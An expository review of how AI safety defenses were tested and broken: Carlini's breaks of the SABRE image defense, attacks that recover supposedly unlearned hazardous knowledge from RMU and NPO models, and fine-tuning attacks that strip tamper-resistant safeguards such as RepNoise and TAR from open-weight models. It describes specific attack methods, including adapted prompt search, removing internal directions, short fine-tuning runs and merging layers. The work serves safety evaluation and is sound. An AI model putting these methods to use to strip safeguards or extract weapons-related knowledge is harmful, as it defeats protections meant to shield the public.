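Diallo and Patras replied that SABRE removes noise from its inputs, which raises its accuracy. Carlini answered that submitting the unaltered image would then be a stronger attack than any they had used. Even if their explanation is correct, the evaluation would still be too weak.

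### One line at a time

SABRE's designers used BPDA on their cleaning step. BPDA substitutes a smooth approximation for a step that has no usable gradient, but the cleaning step already had one, so the approximation replaced a good gradient with a worse one.

A toy filter shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the filter replaces each of two neighboring pixels, a and b, with their average. The loss has a slope of +3 in the first output and −5 in the second. Both outputs equal (a + b)/2, so the real slope for either pixel is

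½ × 3 + ½ × (−5) = −1,

and the attacker should darken both. If he instead treats the filter as though it left the pixels alone, he gets slopes of +3 for a and −5 for b. He brightens a and darkens b by the same amount, and their average stays where it was. He can repeat this as often as he likes without changing anything the classifier sees.

Carlini removed BPDA from the cleaning step, and SABRE's accuracy fell to 0%.

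Diallo and Patras told Carlini that the code they had released was incomplete. Their second version added a step that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not described. Carlini's post shows the line that sets the amount of rounding based on ε. When ε is 0.08 or more, the code rounds to the nearest whole number, making every pixel pure black or pure white. When ε is smaller, it rounds to the nearest tenth.

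Plain rounding of this kind gives MNIST digits some real protection, because most of their pixels are already close to black or white. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding returns it to 0. Color photos don't get the same protection. With ε = 0.031 and rounding to tenths, about 62% of evenly spread values are close enough to a rounding boundary for an attacker to push them across. Rounding then turns a change of at most 0.031 into a change of 0.1, which is about three times larger.

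Exact rounding has no usable slope, which leaves an attacker stuck, so BPDA was appropriate here. The designers instead used a smooth imitation of rounding whose slope pointed the wrong way, leading an attacker away from the images he was looking for. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding step, again by changing one line. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that this brought robust accuracy below baseline levels.

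The designers then said that this version was also incomplete and needed adjusting for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the details. He also asked the conference's program chairs, but got neither code nor a description, so he published what he had. Three weeks later the designers sent him a third version, with about 300 changed lines that their paper again did not describe. It contained a rounding step with a slope of zero, which attackers had known how to get around since at least 2018. Carlini disabled one line while the attack ran, and accuracy fell to 0% again.

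With the fourth version, the attack worked better when Carlini reversed its steps. This shouldn't happen if the gradient is correct. A small step of size α along the gradient changes the loss by about

α∇ℓ · ∇ℓ = α‖∇ℓ‖²,

which is never negative. A step in the opposite direction changes it by about −α‖∇ℓ‖², so it should make the image easier to classify. If it makes the image harder to classify instead, the attack is not following the gradient of the loss. An attack that goes the wrong way could also explain how accuracy rose under attack in the published paper, though that is a guess about the original tests.

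Carlini and the designers still disagree about whether the later versions were the defense described in the paper. Diallo and Patras say they left out the extra steps because conference papers have limited space and the steps were not fundamental to the method. Carlini replies that if SABRE doesn't need the extra steps, his first attack broke it, and if it does, the paper should have described them.

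He is right that nobody could have built a working SABRE from the paper alone. But if the first code release was incomplete, breaking it doesn't show which mistake produced the published figures. The 93% is wrong whichever version of the code the designers ran. Diallo's web page still listed the paper in March 2026, with no mention of the break or a correction.

All four bugs made the defense look stronger, as one would expect if bugs mostly weaken attacks. They show how this can happen, but they are weak evidence that it usually does, because they are not four independent cases. The same team supplied every version, and it supplied the later ones in response to attacks that had just worked. A bug that made SABRE look weak would have sent the designers back to the code, so the bugs that remained were likely to be ones that made it look strong.

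### A rival that looked too weak

Diallo and Patras also compared SABRE with adversarial training, one of the few defenses that had held up in the 2018 retest. They implemented adversarial training so badly that attacks on it succeeded over 70% of the time in their tests, compared with the known rate of 11%.

The faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning had made an attack look better than it was, whereas this one made a new defense look better. Designers who propose a defense compare its rate with a rival's, so if they overstate the rival's rate by 59 percentage points, they overstate their own advantage by the same amount. With the rival at 70% instead of 11%, any new defense with a rate between the two will look like progress when it is a step backward.

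Counting evaluation errors by direction therefore requires looking at what the authors were trying to prove. This error favored the new defense even though it exaggerated an attack. A better attack on SABRE would not have exposed it, but reviewers could have caught it without any code by comparing the rival's score with the one in earlier work.

### Why reviewers let it through

Carlini notes that he and others had already explained the gray-square argument in two papers. He and colleagues had also published a checklist of common evaluation flaws in 2019.

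The same conference had made a similar mistake a year earlier, when it accepted a defense called AI-Guardian. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) found that the defense was no more robust than an undefended network. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions.

His 2024 post describes two impossible claims in a paper from that 2023 conference. The paper claimed that attackers succeed only about 30% of the time when they may change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any picture with any other. The paper also claimed that the defense withstands an attacker who overwrites the central 90% of the image, which in MNIST nearly always contains the whole digit.

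In his 2020 post about the thirteen broken defenses, Carlini blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers. With so many submissions, he wrote, some defenses will be reviewed only by people who have never tested one, and a few of those will be accepted by luck. He added that checking someone else's evaluation is even harder than doing your own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues say that even expert researchers find these defenses hard to evaluate.

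That could explain why nobody noticed the first bug. Using BPDA had been standard advice for years, so a reviewer who checked whether Diallo and Patras had used it would have been reassured to find it. But the shortage of experts can't be the whole explanation, because a reviewer needs no skill at attacking networks to see that a gray square is unreadable.

Carlini guesses that people don't realize how hard it is to defend an image classifier. He compares SABRE to a paper claiming to prove that P = NP, a statement in theoretical computer science that most experts believe is false. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about the subject would find such a paper suspicious and call in an expert. Reviewers apparently aren't as suspicious of a defense with extraordinary results. To someone who doesn't know the 10% limit, 93% accuracy under a huge perturbation looks like a reason to accept the paper.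 Carlini also says the volunteer reviewers were either unable to review the paper correctly or too overworked to do so.

Nobody has much to gain from finding such mistakes after publication. Carlini thinks that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could break defenses like SABRE, and he is surprised that dozens aren't racing to do it. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who beats him to breaking the next such defense that appears at a top security conference.

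## Unlearning: dangerous knowledge hidden rather than removed

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models still have the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak can extract it. Unlearning is meant to delete that knowledge, such as how to make viruses more contagious, so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. Developers could instead filter such material out of the training data, but for a finished model that means retraining it from scratch, which is very expensive.

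Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a way to measure whether unlearning works. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about topics close to weapons, such as the research that would come before building one, and left out actual weapons instructions. They reasoned that a model with a low score probably can't help with the weapon either. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. Testers ignore what the model writes and check whether the letter it rates as most likely, out of A, B, C and D, matches the correct answer, just as they would compare an image classifier's label with the true one.

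### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, now known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, which represent what the model has computed about the text so far. RMU retrains three early layers so that dangerous texts produce noise and harmless texts produce the same activations as before. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the loss that this training brings down:

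average of ‖a − c·u‖² over dangerous tokens + α × average of ‖a − a₀‖² over harmless tokens.

Here a stands for the new activations and a₀ for the original model's. The vector u is a random direction fixed throughout training. The constant c sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much weight the training gives to keeping activations on harmless text unchanged.

Łucki and colleagues found that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords. Once a dangerous one appears in a prompt, noise distorts the activations of every later token, and the model writes gibberish. Most of the tests below use Zephyr-7B, a small open model with 32 layers. RMU leaves the weights of 29 of those layers unchanged, so any dangerous knowledge stored in them remains.

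### What the original tests missed

RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, which is close to guessing. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Li and colleagues knew that a low score might only mean that the model was hiding its knowledge, so they ran two further checks. (The version of their paper with these checks calls the method CUT and chooses the direction of the push differently.) One check used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. The probes did barely better than guessing, and Li and colleagues concluded that their method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

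But a probe reads activations, so it can miss knowledge stored in the weights. Łucki and colleagues found that in the original Zephyr the correct answer becomes readable only around layer 19, well after layers 5 to 7, where RMU injects its noise. The probes probably found no answer because the noise had stopped the model from computing one, which would happen whether or not the later layers still held the knowledge.

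The other check was a prompt search called GCG, which adds a string of tokens to the end of a question and keeps swapping them until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Li and colleagues tried it on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. GCG jailbroke the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

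Łucki and colleagues explain why this search was a poor fit for RMU. In these models, a token's activations depend only on the tokens before it, so a string at the end of a question can't stop an earlier dangerous word from setting off the noise. They therefore put the string at the front and changed the search's objective to reward strings that brought the early layers' activations close to the original model's. Strings tuned on six questions raised accuracy on the whole biology set to 53.9%, recovering about 70% of the accuracy RMU had removed.

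Another attack cancels the noise directly. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues compared the unlearned model's activations on dangerous prompts with the original model's and took the average difference. This gives a direction r, scaled to length 1. While the model runs, they subtract whatever part of the activations lies along it:

a′ = a − (a · r) r.

This changes no weights, and it raised accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. An attacker who already has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one. But when Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, accuracy still reached between 52.5% and 54.6%.

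The researchers ran the same attacks on two other versions of Zephyr. One was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes a model's old answers less likely. The other, for comparison, was trained to refuse questions on the dangerous topics. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scores 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
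|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer off an intermediate layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adapted prompt search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting 1% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Training on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Training on five dangerous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing internal directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

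The top row alone should worry anyone who relies on WMDP scores, because refusal training produced the lowest score of the three even though it isn't meant to remove any knowledge.

Unlearning resisted some attacks better than refusal training. Reading answers off intermediate layers recovered almost none of the hidden knowledge from the RMU model, and NPO resisted every attack better than refusal training. But RMU did worse than refusal training against the other five attacks, and NPO lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

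### Recovered or relearned?

Training on ten harmless examples raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU by 31.7 percentage points, or about 400 more correct answers on the 1,273 biology questions. The examples came from ordinary biology material that WMDP classifies as safe to keep. Ten such examples can't teach a model 400 answers about dangerous biology, so most of those answers must have been in the weights already.

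Recovery is harder to interpret when it comes from training on dangerous examples. Five examples are unlikely to have taught the model enough to score 62.4%, but if a tester used a thousand, correct answers could come from old knowledge that the training uncovered or from the training teaching the answers again. Testers could compare the model's progress with that of a model that never had the knowledge, but Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that no reliable baseline of this kind is available.

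They get around the problem by using facts that don't help anyone guess one another. Knowing when one treaty was signed, for example, says nothing about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The test has four steps:

1. Unlearn a large set of such facts.
2. Split the set at random into two parts, T and V.
3. Train the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Training on T can't teach the model V. It can only undo whatever was stopping the model from answering, so any knowledge of V that comes back was there all along. Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. If θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the true answer to a question, the method has removed the answer when

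I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information. In words, someone who studied the unlearned weights could do no better than guess.

They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on V returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, a "recovery" of 42%. An 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original model's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

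This result is convincing because Deeb and Roger also ran the test in cases where they already knew whether the model had the knowledge. They invented people with random birthdays and trained a model that had never seen any of them on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, so training on T reveals very little about V. They taught another model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, which guaranteed that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

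The test doesn't always reveal hidden knowledge, either. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays in the ordinary way and then unlearned them, two of the three methods kept accuracy on V under 35% even after retraining. Facts that a tester has recently added are apparently easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. Some popular unlearning benchmarks use recently added facts, including TOFU, which consists of biographies of invented authors. These benchmarks can therefore make an unlearning method look better than it would be on real dangerous knowledge.

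A low score on V still doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on the facts in T might not uncover those in V.

### What RMU claimed

RMU was designed to resist a black-box attacker, who can't delete weights or edit activations. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed far more access, and note that the original RMU paper had already reported that training on the full set of dangerous texts undoes RMU. Most of the attacks in the table therefore fall outside RMU's threat model and don't show that it fails against the attacker it was designed to resist.

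But Li and colleagues also claimed that the knowledge was gone, not just inaccessible, and both of their checks used the model's internals, so it is fair to test that claim with the same access. The adapted prompt search is also closer to the threat model than it looks. Finding the string requires access to the weights, but the string is ordinary text that someone without that access could paste into a chat window.

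The evidence from true black-box attacks is mixed. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people jailbroke RMU by hand, although it had resisted many automated attacks. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tried two automated black-box attacks on the same public RMU version of Zephyr. Under these attacks, the model scored 30.9% and 26.1% on the biology questions, no better than the 31.7% it scored without an attack. The same attacks worked much better on another unlearning method, ELM, and one raised accuracy from 26.6% to 54.1%.

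Multiple-choice scores may also exaggerate what an attacker gains. Łucki and colleagues found that some of their strings got the RMU model to discuss the dangerous topics again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings with the best scores didn't always restore its ability to converse.

### Evolved prompts

Researchers have since automated the search for black-box prompts. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each question, kept the versions that came closest to drawing out the right answer, and repeated the process with those, trying up to 4,220 versions per question. On 100 WMDP biology questions, six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B scored between 21% and 32% when asked plainly, and between 31% and 93% with the rewritten questions.

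The 93% is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. A question counts as recovered if any version of it gets the right letter. A model that guessed afresh each time would be right at least once in ten tries with probability

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

Real models don't make a new guess each time, and the low scores for some of the six show that rewording often fails to change the answer. But finding out how much of the 93% is luck would require running the same search on a model that never had the knowledge, and Rybak and colleagues don't report such a test.

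The model that writes the prompts sees the correct answer and sometimes gives it away, though its instructions forbid this. In the paper's step-by-step example, the question is where an invented author grew up. Asked plainly, the unlearned model named the right city, Karachi, but the judge gave this leak a low score and didn't count it. The judge then counted the model's longer answer to later prompts as a successful attack, even though those prompts mentioned Karachi.

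Diamant and colleagues had similar trouble with another attack in which a language model writes the prompts. The model kept adding clues to the questions, so they left the attack out of their results.

A lucky guess is much less likely on TOFU, where the model has to write out an answer. Rybak and colleagues raised the success rate there from 0.25% to 16.5% against RMU, and from 2% to 60% against a variant of NPO. Leaked answers could inflate these figures too, but repeated sampling without any rewriting already reached 45% against the NPO variant, so the model still had much of that knowledge.

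### Models too damaged to attack

A failed attack on an unlearned model can also mean that the model no longer works. Diamant and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 8B and found that the model answered only 28.1% of the biology questions correctly under their strongest jailbreak, compared with 60.1% for the NPO variant. They describe this as robust erasure, but RMU had also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60% to 40%. On 100 safe questions about neighboring areas of biology, its accuracy fell from 100% to 26%, which is no better than guessing. The cybersecurity version scored 23% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing, so no attack could have extracted much from it.

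The public RMU version of Zephyr works better overall, and the strength of the attack matters more for it. Diamant and colleagues (2026) reached 36.4% using the adapted prompt search from Łucki and colleagues (2024), who had reached 53.9% on the same model. An attack's success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, so the higher figure is the better guide. Someone who read only the 2026 paper would think RMU much stronger than the 2024 paper had shown it to be.

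Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, offer a way to tell resistance to retraining from collapse. They used twelve methods to unlearn the WMDP topics from Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained eleven of the resulting models by the same amount. The model unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points, while three others regained at most about one point, which looks like excellent resistance.

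They then measured, before and after unlearning, how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions on a given text. On general text unrelated to weapons, RMU had changed these sensitivities by 0.24%. The three "resistant" methods had changed them by 11% to 15% and made the models far worse at predicting ordinary text. Retraining these models brought back little because unlearning had damaged them so badly. Another three models regained nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, so there was nothing to regain.

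One of the collapsed models came from gradient difference, a method that trains a model to do badly on dangerous texts and well on others. The same method held up best against the evolved prompts in *REBEL*, at 31%. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports no confirmed recovery of knowledge from a model unlearned this way after removing internal directions. These tests used different unlearned models, so the others may not have collapsed, but a tester should rule out collapse before concluding that the method removed any knowledge.

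A general exam is enough to detect a complete collapse in a model's abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the methods with large changes on general text also had large drops in general accuracy. But a general exam can miss damage to knowledge closely related to the dangerous topic. The public RMU version of Zephyr lost only about one point on MMLU, while its accuracy on the safe questions about related biology fell from 98% to 47%.

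## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban users. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can do none of this, and it can't take the weights back. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to train it away, which is usually easy. A few steps of fine-tuning undo ordinary refusal training, and fine-tuning on ten harmless examples undid most of RMU's unlearning.

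Some researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that outlast further training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of these defenses, RepNoise and TAR, because their designers had stated clear threat models and said what would count as failure. Both threat models assume an attacker who only fine-tunes, and the retest kept to that assumption. Carlini co-authored the paper, so this retest is not independent of the ones on image classifiers.

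### How RepNoise and TAR work

Fine-tuning repeats the step

θ_new = θ − η∇ℓ(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss on the attacker's training examples and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

RepNoise prepares a model for this by training it to bring down

loss on harmless text − α × loss on harmful answers + β × distance from noise.

The last term compares the model's activations on harmful questions, at every layer, with random noise. The RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker had trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

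TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It also begins by pushing activations on dangerous text toward random values. Then it trains the model against simulated attackers:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps.
2. Measure how confidently the copy predicts other dangerous text.
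3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave the copy less confident.
4. Repeat this 750 times, with a second loss that preserves performance on harmless text.

Working out how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps would take too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + δ, so it can use the gradient at the attacked weights to update the original ones.

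The first version of the TAR paper claimed that the method resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and had been tested against 28 attackers. It mainly measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

### Five runs instead of one

Fine-tuning results depend partly on the order of the training examples, which is normally set by a number called the random seed. RepNoise's test code didn't shuffle the examples, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else and ran each attack with five seeds. At the two higher of the three learning rates in the original tests, the most successful attack run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine but reflected a lucky order of examples.

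TAR's designers reported that two of the attacks in the retest failed completely and that a third raised accuracy to about 45%. With five random seeds per attack, the best run of each exceeded 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. A real attacker could also run an attack five times and keep the best model.

TAR's code was set to shuffle the examples, but a software library replaced the chosen seeds with a default. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that, because of this bug, their tests used only example orders that had already appeared in the defense's training. After fixing it, they confirmed that results after 1,000 steps depend on the seed. Their revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports that the attacker's loss stays high for the first 500 steps regardless of example order.

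### Better training code and a gentler start

Both teams had written their own fine-tuning code. When Qi and colleagues switched to a standard trainer from Hugging Face, a company whose open-source tools are widely used, the attacks became more consistent and generally stronger. The RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one.

A bug in RepNoise's code may explain part of the difference. The attack in that code was supposed to teach the model harmful answers, but the loss also covered the questions and the padding (filler tokens that make all examples equally long). If 40 of an example's 200 tokens belong to the answer, the other 160 count toward the loss but have nothing to do with the attacker's goal. Qi and colleagues fixed the bug, but they also changed how the model's answers were sampled, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change affected the result.

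They also found that about 75% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. The overlap could have helped either the defense or the attacker, since both had trained on those questions. When they used separate sets of questions, the defended model still did no better than the undefended one.

TAR still made some attacks less reliable. Qi and colleagues found that in two of the original attacks, the gradients were enormous at the start and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that the first few updates were large enough to damage the model.

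A single weight w with loss 50w² shows how this can happen. The slope is 100w. With a learning rate of 0.03, each step takes w to w − 3w = −2w, which doubles its distance from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.005, each step halves the distance. Many developers therefore use a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises gradually.

One of the original attacks on TAR used a 30-step warm-up. Qi and colleagues extended it to 100 steps and then gradually lowered the learning rate. With these changes, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy without noticeably more computation.

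Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem while designing TAR. An earlier objective raised the attacker's loss for only the first few steps, so they chose one that kept it high throughout the simulated attack. The finished model still seems to have relied on making the start of fine-tuning difficult for the attacker. Image-classifier defenses with exploding gradients had the same weakness.

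### Knowledge that the test format hid

The first public release of TAR scored about 25% on the standard WMDP test, which uses bare questions and compares only the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues then put the questions in the format that Llama 3 normally uses for chats. The model tended to answer in sentences, so they had people or the language model GPT-4o read each full answer and identify the choice. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

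The chat format accounts for only part of this rise. When Qi and colleagues used the chat format but still compared the four answer letters, the defended model scored between 30% and 35%. The undefended model's score fell on the same test, from 71% to between 50% and 57%, so comparing letters is a poor way to measure what a model knows when it tends to answer in a sentence.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their training data. The supposedly harmless text used to teach the model what to keep contained a lot of the material the model was meant to lose. They cleaned the data and trained a second release, whose score stayed near 25% in either format. The results above on seeds and warm-up all come from this second release.

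But the TAR-defended model often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish, and it complied with more harmful requests on other topics than the undefended model did. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. Its score on MMLU, the general exam TAR's designers had used to check for side effects, fell much less, from 65.7% to 55.0%.

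RepNoise and TAR also failed to remove what they were supposed to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on text that the defense was designed to preserve.

### The mean of 28 attackers

TAR's main results table gave the mean accuracy over all 28 attackers. Twenty of them used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a popular method that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA got past TAR in the designers' own tests, but two attackers out of 28 have little effect on the mean.

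The revised paper reports an average accuracy on biology of 35.2% for TAR and 64.9% for RMU, across 26 attackers with three seeds each. Very different sets of results could average to 35.2%. In the table, 28.1% is TAR's real accuracy before any attack, and the other individual results are invented.

| Results of the attacks | Mean | Accuracy if the attacker picks the best |
|---|---|---|
| 26 attacks reach 35.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
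| 21 attacks stay at 28.1%, 5 reach 65% | 35.2% | 65% |
| The same, plus 20 more that stay at 28.1% | 32.1% | 65% |

The last two rows describe the same model. Adding a weak attack lowers the mean but not the maximum, so a team that reports the mean will make its defense look stronger if it tries twenty more variations on a failed attack. The mean would be the right figure if attackers chose a method at random and never tried another. Tamirisa and colleagues also show the result for each attacker, so a careful reader could find the ones that succeeded.

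### Raising the attacker's costs

The designers had disclosed some of these weaknesses. RepNoise's designers had said that high learning rates break it and that it may work only on the kind of harmful data it was trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues write that TAR's resistance to LoRA and to some learning rates varies, and that it lowers general accuracy by 10.6 points on average. They add that such safeguards "can eventually be circumvented" and present TAR as a way to increase the resources an attacker initially needs.

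A modest safeguard could still be worth having. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe, whose rating may certify that an expert with common burglary tools would need more than 15 minutes to open it. Such a safeguard could also prevent accidents, because companies sometimes remove a model's safeguards unintentionally when they fine-tune it on their own harmless data. TAR did well in one such test, in which fine-tuning on economics texts raised the model's economics scores by five points but its WMDP biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

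The comparison with a safe is limited because a burglar has to start again with every safe, while one person who removes a model's safeguards can post the result for everyone else. Making removal harder therefore protects a published model only if it deters *every* capable attacker.

A safeguard also has to take a substantial amount of fine-tuning to remove. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how much it took for ten earlier defenses, most of them unlearning methods, at five learning rates. Domenic Rosati was also first author on the RepNoise paper. For three of the defenses and four of the learning rates, the table gives the average number of steps until accuracy on WMDP biology passed 60%, or the accuracy after 510 steps if it hadn't passed 60% by then.

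| Learning rate | No defense | RMU | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 steps | 55.8% | 46.8% | 30.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 steps | 40 steps | 40 steps | 126 steps |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps | 66 steps |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 steps | 23 steps | 33 steps | 66 steps |

Someone who tested only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR works very well. At the highest rate, all ten defenses gave way within an average of 126 steps. TAR did slow the attacker down several times over, but 66 steps is still a very short training run, and well inside the 500 steps for which its designers claim resistance. (They worked with Llama 3, and this study used Llama 3.1, so the models are not identical.)

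Rosati and colleagues also propose a defense, SpecDef, and prove a limit on it. SpecDef multiplies some of the values in a layer by a large number and adds a second layer that cancels the change. For example, if a model computes w × x, replacing w with two weights, a = 10,000w and b = 1/10,000, leaves the output the same, because b × a = w. But the output's slope with respect to b is 10,000 times w × x, so an ordinary training step wrecks the model. At high enough multipliers, fine-tuning with a standard optimizer failed at every learning rate they tested.

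The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who understands the trick can merge the two layers again. They prove that, for a broad class of defenses that slow training down, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the speed by adding layers, with overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They therefore consider slowing training useful for preventing accidental misuse but think it offers little security against a determined attacker.

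### Tuning every attack

A defense's designers and its critics can each choose the settings that suit them. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) reduce this freedom in *TAMPERBENCH* by automatically searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. A judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied.

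They counted only settings that lowered the model's score on a general exam by at most 10%. Without that rule, some attacks look more effective than they are. The version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on the exam, so it may have complied with dangerous requests without giving much useful help.

Even with the rule, every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses. TAR did best among these, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. TamperBench measures refusals, so it does not directly test TAR's main claim, which concerned dangerous knowledge.

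Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defenses to resist a weakened attack, which had at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Against this attack, one of the defenses, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, none of the tuned defenses brought the score below 0.82. A paper that reported only the first result would make Booster look excellent.

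A review of earlier work found a similar gap across the field. Papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defenses last only several hundred when other teams test them.

### A recent claim and its tests

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes BECON, a defense that trains a model so that harmful examples produce only a small gradient. BECON also makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training further. The abstract describes the result as "robust defense against adversarial fine-tuning".

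Its designers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA on only harmful examples. They varied the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data) one at a time. The table shows, for each attack, the share of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as harmful.

| Epochs | Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.5% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
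| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.1% | 9.6% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 55.8% | 54.5% | 47.9% |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 54.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 10⁻³ | 54.9% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 10⁻⁵ | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 10⁻⁵ | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 75 | 10⁻⁵ | 55.8% | 53.5% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON clearly beats the other two defenses under the mildest attacks. Its designers say it also holds up better under many of the strongest ones, but the three usually score within a few points of each other on those, and RepNoise does better at several intermediate attack strengths. The designers acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

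Even that depends on the attacker's settings. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attacker needs between 20 and 50 epochs to get harmful answers half the time, which is a real burden. But raising the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, which takes no extra effort, gives almost the same result in five epochs.

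## Guardrails against jailbreaks and prompt injection

A company that keeps its model on its own servers faces a weaker attacker than one that publishes the weights, because outsiders can't retrain the model. They can only give it text, either by typing a request (a jailbreak) or by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read (a prompt injection). Guardrails are supposed to make that text harmless.

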